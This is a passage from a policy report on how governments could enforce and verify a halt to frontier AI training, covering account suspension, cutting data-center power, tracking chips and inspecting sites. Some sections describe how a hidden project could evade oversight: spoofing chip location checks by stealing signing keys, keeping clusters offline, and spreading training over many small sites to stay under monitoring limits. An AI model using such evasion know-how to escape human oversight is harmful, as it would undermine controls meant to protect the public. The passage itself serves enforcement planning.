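Google reversed its mistake seven minutes after the emergency ticket, but Railway needed another nine and a half hours to recover. Railway has more than three million users running about 10 million services, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026). A government that suspended the wrong account could do a lot of damage before anyone corrected the error.

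Railway's workloads on AWS and on its own hardware kept running (webhosting.today, 2026), but customers could not reach them because the connections depended on Google. A training run could likewise continue while its developer was locked out, since it does not need the developer to be logged in. To end a run, the provider has to stop the servers as well as revoke the developer's passwords.

For a large developer, a provider would probably take these steps:

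1. It blocks new jobs and revokes the developer's credentials, including those of its AI agents.
2. It shuts down the servers in the training clusters, using a management system that works even if the developer controls the software on them.
3. It locks the storage that holds the checkpoints, without deleting anything.
4. It searches for other accounts that the developer controls, such as those of subsidiaries.

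The provider could finish the first three steps within a few hours, because it knows which buildings its biggest customers use. Searching for other accounts might take one to three days, or longer if the developer had rented chips through a reseller.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Microsoft's 2025 cutoff of services to an Indian oil company did not last. On July 18, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs a refinery that can process 400,000 barrels a day. Russia's state oil company, Rosneft, owns 49.13 percent of Nayara. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara but later restored them, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports.

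When Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, employees lost Outlook email and Teams, and the company temporarily turned to Rediff, an Indian provider (Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara complained that Microsoft was also denying it access to its own data, although it had paid for its licenses in full (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)).

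Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. On July 28 the court issued a notice to Microsoft, a formal step that only calls on the other side to respond. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing (WorldECR, 2025). Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). Microsoft restored the services 12 days after the sanctions.

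Microsoft, an American company, was applying European law in India, where EU sanctions do not bind the courts. An American provider that cut off an American developer on Washington's orders would be in a much stronger legal position. The case is more worrying for data centers abroad, where a local court could order a provider to restore service while the US government forbade it. The provider would then have to break one country's law.

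Nayara could also replace its email within days, but a developer that lost 100,000 linked chips would find it very hard to rent as many elsewhere. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an order to all five would leave the developer with few other suppliers.

### Telling training from other work

Suspending a developer's whole account would stop its inference as well as its training. The AWS agreement allows AWS to suspend any portion of its services, so a provider could try to stop only the training, but it would have to know which machines were doing it.

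A large pretraining run is fairly easy to recognize. One customer reserves many thousands of chips for weeks, and the chips exchange huge amounts of data with each other but little with the outside world. Inference, by contrast, runs on small groups of chips that constantly receive requests and return answers. A provider can see both patterns without reading the customer's files.

Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation look much more like inference, and providers design their newest sites to run a mix of workloads. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes how the company's Fairwater data centers run pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and synthetic data generation on one shared system and move work among sites.

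A provider could avoid some of this guesswork by switching off the network links between racks. At Fairwater, each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia chips with more than 14 terabytes of pooled memory, and a separate network joins the racks into one computer. A model with a trillion weights needs only one or two terabytes to answer requests, so a single rack can serve customers on its own, and much of the inference could continue without the links. A training run designed for 100,000 chips would have only 72 to work with and would take about 1,400 times as long.

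A cloud provider could cut the network links between racks, which would stop the largest pretraining runs within minutes and would not require the provider to read any files. RL could continue on a smaller scale, since each rack could still attempt tasks and save the results. Some inference systems spread a model over several racks and would slow down or fail. No provider appears to have tried this to enforce a halt.

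### How electricity reaches the chips

When a developer owns its machines and ignores an order, the government can try to cut power to the machines. Electricity usually reaches a large data center over a high-voltage transmission line. A substation lowers the voltage, and cables carry the power into the buildings, where it passes through a battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) before reaching the racks.

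A utility can disconnect a data center in a fraction of a second by opening circuit breakers at the substation. But the data center's equipment is built to keep running through a power outage. Batteries take over immediately and last long enough for backup generators, usually diesel, to start. The generators can then run the site for as long as they have fuel.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes several designs for backup power. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.) Some data centers have central uninterruptible power supplies of 2 to 5 MW each, so a campus with 770 MW of computing equipment would need 154 to 385 of them. Others put small units of 3 to 4 kW in the server racks. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel attached to a diesel engine. All of these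 are inside the data center, so a utility cannot turn them off.

Some AI sites lack this protection. Microsoft left out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the chips at Fairwater Atlanta, one of the five largest AI data centers, because it considered the local grid reliable enough. It expects power to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. An outage disrupts a training run less than it disrupts a bank's computers, because the run can restart from its last checkpoint. Cutting the grid feed would stop Fairwater Atlanta's chips almost at once.

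### How long backup fuel lasts

Data centers with diesel generators commonly store enough fuel for one to three days at full load. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours of fuel. Many operators also have contracts for emergency deliveries and could keep running for weeks if trucks could reach the sites.

Fuel deliveries would be difficult for a very large site. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.07 gallons for each kilowatt-hour. For a one-gigawatt campus with enough generators to carry its whole load:

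1,000,000 kW × 24 hours = 24 million kWh a day

24 million kWh × 0.07 gallons = about 1.7 million gallons a day

At 9,000 gallons per tanker truck, the campus would need nearly 190 deliveries a day. Police could stop them by blocking one or two roads. But the operator could make its fuel last longer by running fewer chips. Two days' worth of diesel for the whole campus could run a tenth of it for 20 days.

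### Sites that generate their own power

Many developers are building gas-fired power plants next to their data centers rather than waiting years for a grid connection. In March 2026, data centers worldwide were operating about 2 GW of on-site gas generation, and developers planned about 114 GW more, almost 90 percent of it in the United States (Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026)). Developers will probably never build much of the planned capacity, but on-site gas generation is clearly growing.

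SpaceXAI has gone furthest among the frontier developers in generating its own power. Satellite images show nearly 60 turbines across two of its sites, according to *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, a report by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Cleanview also found that a Vantage data center in Virginia had run entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility could not connect it. The firm expected data centers to have 3 GW of such capacity by the end of 2026.

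OpenAI's site at Abilene uses both on-site gas and the grid. Epoch AI lists three of the six other Stargate sites as relying on power generated on site. Those three have a planned 5.4 GW, more than half of the total for all seven. Amazon and Microsoft are backing gas plants in West Texas that could together produce more than 10 GW, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions* (2026).

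What a grid cut would do therefore depends on the site:

| Power supply | Example | How long the chips run after a grid cut |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, with no backup for the chips | Fairwater Atlanta | Seconds |
| Grid, with batteries and diesel generators | Many data centers in Northern Virginia | About 1–3 days without new fuel |
| Grid and on-site gas | Stargate Abilene | Indefinitely, though perhaps with fewer chips |
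| On-site gas only | Vantage's site in Virginia | A grid cut has no effect |

Most sites with gas turbines burn gas straight from a pipeline and store very little, so the turbines stop soon after the pipeline company closes the valve. Cutting off the gas may be easier than cutting off a diesel site's fuel, but the government would have to involve another company, and some sites could switch to diesel or run for a few hours on large batteries.

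Sites with no grid connection may also escape the rules for large electricity users. In Texas, they generally fall outside the grid operator's connection process (The Energy Mag, *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests*, 2026), although they may have to register with the state. But shutting down an isolated site cannot disturb the public grid.

### Why a sudden cut endangers the grid

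Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers are using. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators carry less load and speed up, so the frequency of the current rises above its normal level (60 hertz in North America). The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage, and the disturbance can spread.

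NERC investigated a clear case from Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

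About 1,500 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid, although the utility had not disconnected anyone. Many of the data centers were set to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW dropped off at that moment. That demand did not return for hours because staff had to reconnect the data centers by hand.

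The 2024 incident did no serious harm. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Operators brought the voltage down by switching off some equipment. NERC was concerned mainly because grid planners had prepared for losing a large power plant, not for losing that much demand at once.

A larger event followed two years later, on July 22, 2026, when another line failed in Northern Virginia and data centers with 2,970 MW of demand disconnected from the grid. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group with 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand across PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or 3.8 percent. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, but operators brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30.

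The second wave matters most for a halt because it shows that one data center disconnecting can cause others to disconnect. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* describes how such a cascade could eventually reach substations and power plants. PJM's experience suggests that a large grid can survive the sudden loss of a one-gigawatt site, but losing several at once would be riskier. According to Epoch AI, the five largest AI sites have 4,419 MW of computing equipment, which implies about 5,700 MW with cooling and other overhead. Texas has more of the sites Epoch tracks than any other state, and its grid has only weak links to neighboring grids.

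Northern Virginia's data centers mostly kept running on their own batteries and generators during both events. If the government had cut their power lines to stop AI training, it would have disturbed the grid without stopping the computing.

Canceling training jobs can cause the same sudden drop in power demand as opening a breaker. If a company ended a run on several hundred thousand chips in one step, the site's demand could fall by hundreds of megawatts within seconds. Microsoft already uses filler computing, limits on its chips and on-site energy storage to smooth the power swings of large jobs. A company that stops voluntarily should still warn the grid operator and end its jobs in batches.

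### Rules for disconnecting large users

Texas has the most detailed American law on this. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, covers new or expanded sites that use more than 75 MW. It contains three arrangements that might look useful for a halt:

- Utilities must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting the power of large users connected after 2025 when the grid operator has to impose blackouts. Critical industrial and gas facilities are exempt.
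- When other reserves run out, the grid operator can have large users with substantial backup generation either switch to it or reduce their consumption.
- The grid operator can pay large users to reduce demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

All three exist to protect the power supply, so a dangerous training run would not by itself justify using them. The second would also fail to stop the run, because the data center could keep computing on its generators. A halt could use the same equipment and procedures if another law allowed it.

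On July 23, 2026, Texas's utility commission approved a 260 MW AI data center beside a wind farm on condition that it could shed its entire load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. The grid operator should give 60 minutes' warning when practicable, according to Utility Dive. The developer, Crusoe, and its customer objected that taking the whole site offline was disproportionate.

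Chris Talley, cofounder of GridTracker, thinks the decision means such sites now need enough backup power to run without the grid for a meaningful period, though he calls this an "untested assumption." If he is right, the decision that makes data centers easier to disconnect will also make disconnecting them a less effective way to stop training.

National rules are still pending. Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for data centers and other large computing sites by the end of the year. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that an October draft applied to sites of at least 50 MW on high-voltage connections. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability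 Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

These standards mainly respond to the concern that data centers disconnect from the grid too readily. PJM expects NERC to add requirements in 2027 for data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances. That would make a planned shutdown of one site less likely to cause nearby data centers to disconnect.

### Shutting down a one-gigawatt campus

Suppose a campus draws 1,000 MW, about as much as a million American homes. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.3 between total power and computing power, about 770 MW goes to the computing equipment and the rest to cooling and other overhead. In this invented example, training and research account for 650 MW of the total, inference for 260 MW, and ordinary cloud services such as websites and databases for 90 MW.

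The Texas decision requires 260 MW to come off in 30 minutes, or about 8.7 MW a minute. The grid could probably take a faster reduction, but at that rate a shutdown with the operator's cooperation might go like this:

| Time after the order | Step | Campus demand at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–1:00 | The operator blocks new jobs and saves checkpoints, while the grid operator prepares power plants to reduce output | 1,000 MW |
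| 1:00–2:15 | The operator stops training and research in ten blocks of 65 MW | 350 MW |
| 2:15–2:45 | It stops inference | 90 MW |
| 2:45–2:55 | It stops the ordinary cloud services | 0 MW |
| 2:55–5:00 | Technicians disable the backup generators, and then the utility opens the breakers | 0 MW |

A halt that leaves inference running would take two hours and 15 minutes, with 350 MW still in use at the end. The times assume the campus is running at full power. Data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so the reduction would take somewhat less time. Idle chips also draw some power, so demand would fall less neatly than in the table.

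Technicians have to disable the generators before the breakers open, or the generators will start automatically and the chips can run again. A campus with diesel backup for its whole load might have more than 300 generators, so two hours is optimistic unless technicians can disable them from a central control room.

If the operator refused to help, the utility could open the breakers in the first minute. The grid would lose 1,000 MW of demand at once, and the campus would switch to batteries and then diesel. If the campus had two days of fuel and received no deliveries, full-scale training would last until the third day. A campus with its own gas plant would continue until someone closed the pipeline valve. Officials might do better to send police and technicians into the buildings, where they could shut off power to the racks within a few hours.

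The side effects would also be much worse without the operator's cooperation. At the revenue per megawatt that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, losing the inference would cost about $17 million a day. The ordinary cloud services use only 9 percent of the campus's electricity, but they could include payment systems, hospital records and millions of small websites. If their owners had not kept copies elsewhere, moving them safely to other data centers could take days. The operator could leave these services running, but a utility could not if it cut power at the substation.

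NERC warns that large users also have to reconnect gradually, because suddenly adding a gigawatt of demand strains the grid as much as suddenly losing it. At the same 8.7 MW a minute, the campus would take almost two hours to return to full power, and restarting all the services would probably take longer.

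## Finding chips outside the known data centers

A government can cut off a data center only if it knows where the data center is. Before claiming that 99 percent of frontier training had stopped, it would have to search for undeclared chips.

The difficulty of finding chips depends mostly on how many are in one place. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider a data center with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find.

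### Following chips from the factory

The search would start with paperwork. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so authorities can get a fairly good count of production. They can follow the chips through the sales records of designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and of server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Customs records show which chips crossed a border. Authorities can also order owners to declare their chips, then check the declarations against the sales records.

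Some chips will be missing from the declarations even if no one is hiding any. Epoch AI's estimates imply that at the end of 2025 buyers had not yet installed about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold. Those chips were in transit, in warehouses or waiting for a building. Even if the authorities could match 99 percent of the 20 million to an address, the remaining 200,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 20 clusters of 10,000. The world's stock has probably tripled since then, so 1 percent would now be about 600,000.

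Financial and supply chain records are least useful for finding the chips that matter most. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that smuggled chips may be missing from these records. Investigators can still start with the last buyer known to have had a missing chip, whom sales records can identify.

### Power, heat and people

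A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 110 MW, including cooling, if it used as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2. A site that size needs a substation and a high-voltage line, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. An owner could bury the line, but the digging would show up in satellite images.

A cluster of 10,000 chips would need only about 11 MW. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centers this small. That is plausible for a building made for the purpose, but an owner could instead put the chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power. An aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, so an extra 11 MW would barely change its consumption. The draft treaty's plan therefore includes inspecting smelters and desalination plants, where inspectors would immediately recognize the server racks and cooling equipment.

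A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 1 MW, no more than a large office building. Authorities would search for one mainly through sales records and human sources. Police can interview the workers who install the cooling, deliver the servers and repair broken chips. They can also pay informants or pose as chip dealers. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as more useful for finding chips in another country than at home, because inspectors have fewer other sources abroad.

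### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A chip that is online can help prove where it is. The check has three steps:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which only that chip should be able to produce.

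Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), or two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The message has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km from the server.

The chip could be much closer than that. Cables take indirect routes, routers hold each message briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 ms and the detours and routers add 2 ms, a chip only 400 km away will also answer after 10 ms. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The server could subtract the usual signing time to get a tighter limit, but the owner could then cheat by making the chip sign faster. If the server subtracts 4 ms and the chip signs in 1 ms, the chip can be 300 km beyond the calculated limit.

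Even a rough limit on a chip's distance can expose some smuggling. Suppose an exporter has permission to send chips to Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 ms to reach a server in Singapore, while a chip in the city could reply within a few milliseconds. The check works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so the distance would add less than 2 ms to a reply from a chip just across the border. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

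An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer is much harder. A virtual private network can disguise the chip's internet address, but it only adds to the delay. An owner could send messages by radio or by laser through the air, at about 300 km per ms. A chip that replies in 10 ms could then be up to 1,500 km away instead of 1,000, so a cautious inspector would use the larger figure.

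The most serious attack is to steal the secret key. If a smuggler copies it from the chip to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer can send the correct responses while the chip runs in China. A smuggler could also hack the server that times the responses. And a chip that is in Singapore will pass the check even if a Chinese developer is renting it over the internet.

A chip without an internet connection can't respond to a remote check. A training run inside one building doesn't need a connection, so a hidden cluster could stay offline for months. A missing response is also weak evidence that someone has hidden a chip, because chips go offline for repairs and network faults. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips were offline on an ordinary day, inspectors would have to look for 1,000 chips without knowing which ones someone had hidden.

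### Which chips an update could cover

Many recent AI chips already have protected hardware that could sign location checks, so their owners could add the checks through a software or firmware update. But Scher and colleagues note that owners could refuse the update, and that current chips probably could not withstand an attack by a government. They suggest bundling the update with security patches that owners want anyway. This might work on a small company but is unlikely to work on a secret state project.

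| Installed chips | What an update could add | What would need new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell, sold since late 2024 | Signed location checks, if the owner cooperates | Checks that the owner can't switch off |
| Nvidia Hopper, including the H100 | Probably the same, with fewer security features | Checks that the owner can't switch off |
| Older Nvidia chips, such as the A100 | A reported location, with weaker proof of which chip is answering | Strong signed checks |
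| Google and Huawei chips | Whatever Google or Huawei chooses to support | Unclear from public information |
| Any chip that stays offline | Nothing | A chip that stops working unless it proves its location |

Barnett recommends that governments require an always-on mechanism in the next generation of chips. A chip would have to prove its location securely to function, so taking it offline would eventually make it useless. Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that could resist a government to take another two to five years to develop. They are optimistic that owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years, but only if authorities were already tracking those chips.

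New hardware would also leave existing chips uncovered. If the total stock keeps growing 3.3 times a year, chips sold before a given date will make up only about 30 percent of it a year later. But the old chips would still exist, and whether a hidden project could get enough of them depends on their number rather than their share of the world's supply.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

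Congress is close to requiring a form of tracking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling to China. It would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

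The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Three security companies that support the bill make location technology and would profit from the requirements.

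Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The bill would give the commerce secretary up to a year after it becomes law to require a mechanism on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. Periodic inspections would satisfy the requirement. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit, and argues that inspections should happen at random or on very short notice.

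As of December 5, 2026, the act is not law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defense bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed, and leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. If this one becomes law with the March deadline, exporters will have to comply by about the end of 2027.

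The act covers only chips abroad, so it would do little for a halt inside the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. It could help most in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. Chinese owners would probably resist any tracking. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. A year later, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the Chinese government's objections to putting the chip bills in the defense bill.

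Nvidia has begun requiring some customers to track their chips, without waiting for Congress. On November 30, it said that neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American export officials. It estimates location from server data and message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

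Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. If each were a Blackwell worth 2.5 H100s, that would be 250,000 H100-equivalents, or slightly more than 1 percent of the total sold by the end of 2025. The new rule will raise the number of chips covered, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to customers who buy chips for their own use. Martin (2026) explains in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free and open source, and helps customers monitor the health of their chips. Honest companies therefore have a reason to install it, but smugglers don't.

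### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. An earlier study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000.

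One criminal case suggests that the lower figures are too low. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 83,000 H100s. The true number would be lower because servers include other parts, but this one alleged scheme would still account for a large share of the 100,000 chips at the bottom of the range.

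Smugglers often send chips through third countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, countries it considers unusually likely to be used to divert chips. Martin reports that one American server company with customers in Malaysia worries about delays even for buyers that have passed its checks.

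If China joined a halt, its government could probably locate most of the chips smuggled into the country quickly, because the Chinese companies that buy them have little reason to hide them from it. But it might not want to admit how many there were, and American officials could not check its figure against sales records. If China stayed out, a million smuggled H100s would be enough for ten training runs of 100,000 chips each.

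### The draft agreement's thresholds and deadlines

The MIRI draft is the most detailed public plan for bringing all these chips under control. It limits the total computing in a training run, measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations:

| Type of training | Amount of computing | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Below 10²² FLOP | No report needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in advance |
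| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are far below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The drafters wanted a safety margin because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

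The draft also requires owners to house any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would exceed the limit, but a single rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips would. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely for permitted work.

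Countries would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find these clusters, register them and move them into declared facilities. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction, so an owner could not report chips as broken and repair them later.

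An appendix sets out a faster schedule for the largest clusters. The last column gives the drafters' estimate of how long each size of cluster would take to reach the 10²⁴ limit:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

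For every cluster size except the largest, the plan's deadline for finding unregistered clusters falls at about the time one could complete a prohibited run. The treaty text requires countries to register clusters of 16 to 100 chips within 120 days, but the plan gives authorities two years to find them. The drafters apparently don't expect everyone to meet the 120-day deadline.

The first two deadlines also assume that governments have tracked large clusters before the agreement takes effect. A government that started without preparation would probably need two to six weeks to find almost all clusters of more than 10,000 chips on its own territory, and three to nine months to find almost all those with more than 1,000. These are rough guesses. Another country's secret project could take years to find.

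A halt to frontier training could begin before authorities had found every cluster of 16 chips, because a cluster that small would take centuries to train a frontier model. A limit as low as 16 chips matters more if the halt lasts for years or if developers learn to combine many small clusters.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

Suppose a project hides 10,000 H100-equivalents and trains on them for 90 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the project gets 40 percent of this:

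10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 7.8 million seconds

4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second × 7.8 million seconds = about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The project would pass the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit on the third day. The drafters estimate 1.2 days for a cluster of this size because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. By the end, the project would have used about 30 times the limit, which is about ten times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

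The hidden project's 90-day total is still well below the current frontier. Developers have not published the totals for their largest 2026 runs, but 100,000 H100-equivalents would produce ten times as much in the same 90 days, about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. All of Colossus 2 would produce almost 150 times as much as the hidden project. The hidden project could run for longer, but it would need about two and a half years to match even the run on 100,000 chips.

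A hidden project would be much more dangerous if it started with a copy of a frontier model. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The project could then spend all its computing on reinforcement learning instead of repeating pretraining. In 90 days it could do about 300 times as much further training as the draft treaty allows for an existing model. A halt that secured the checkpoints would therefore make any hidden chips less useful.

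### Why a later halt would leak more

Barnett argues that finding chips outside the known data centers will get harder the longer governments wait. Most AI compute is in large American data centers, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Governments that expect a halt might also stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centers. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so governments may not notice when the number gets too high.

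Distributed training could make small clusters more useful because it needs fast links only within each cluster. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which separate groups of chips train their own copies of a model and combine their changes only occasionally. In their experiments, the groups combined changes every 500 steps instead of after every step.

With this method, a project could in theory spread 10,000 H100s over 625 sites, each with 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. For a model with 50 billion weights, each site might have to send and receive 200 gigabytes at every exchange, which would take about 27 minutes on an ordinary one-gigabit connection. If a training step took 30 seconds, the sites would exchange results about every four hours, so communication would lengthen training by only about a tenth. The total slowdown would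 probably be larger because the method becomes less efficient with so many sites.

The draft treaty would prohibit such a project, since chips that work together count as one cluster, but the authorities would have to notice that the sites were connected. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a skilled operator might disguise it. Governments could also limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, and a model in training needs at least 14 bytes per weight, so each site could hold a model of at most about 90 billion weights. A lower memory limit would force projects to train smaller models or to split each copy of the model between sites, which would make training much slower.

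Algorithmic progress also helps a hidden project. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how long progress would have to continue before the 90-day run on 10,000 hidden chips could match a larger 90-day run that used the algorithms available when the halt began.

| Run to match | If the computing needed falls 3 times a year | If it falls 60 times a year |
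|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| All of Colossus 2 | 4.5 years | 15 months |

Progress would probably slow during a halt, because researchers need large experiments to learn which ideas work at scale. But if the halt allowed inference, companies could keep using AI agents to look for better algorithms. Barnett thinks governments would need at least some restrictions on AI research to make a halt last more than a few months. A ban on publishing new training methods would be the easiest to enforce, though it would not stop a hidden project from finding its own.

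## Proving to rival states that training has stopped

A government that has located a rival's chips still has to find out what they are being used for. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so an owner's claim to be only running models needs checking, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of ways to check would first need years of research, but that physical access to data centers can often make up for the missing technology.

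*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Two use devices outside the chips, such as network taps and power meters, and the last uses security features inside the chips. The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the others until engineers have developed them much further. Verifying that the chips are off is quicker than using any of these layers, but turning them off also stops inference.

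### Switching sites off

A data center without power can't compute anything, and a rival can confirm that the power is off without seeing any models or code. The two governments could do it in three steps:

1. The owner shuts down the racks, and its government shares readings from the site's electricity meters, including those on any generators.
2. The rival's satellites check that the cooling equipment has stopped giving off heat.
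3. Inspectors lock and seal the breakers that feed the racks, count the chips and install cameras to show whether anyone touches the breakers or removes chips.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if the other country let them in.

Inspectors who relied only on meter readings could miss a fairly large cluster. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt campus, ordinary cloud services used 90 MW. The same power could run roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents at about 1.1 kW each. If the owner wanted to keep its websites and databases online, inspectors would have to look at the machines running them. Satellites could miss activity too, because clouds block infrared light and an owner could restart some chips between passes.

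Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American teams inspected more than 100 Soviet missile sites in 60 days in the summer of 1988. If 20 teams each spent three days per data center, including travel, they would finish in about 15 days. Inspecting all the sites would probably take two to eight weeks from the day the governments agree to admit inspectors. Inspectors could probably confirm the shutdown of the five largest sites within the first week.

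The main drawback is that switching off the five largest sites would cost their operators nearly $9 billion a month, at the revenue per megawatt used earlier.

### Auditors, interviews and informants

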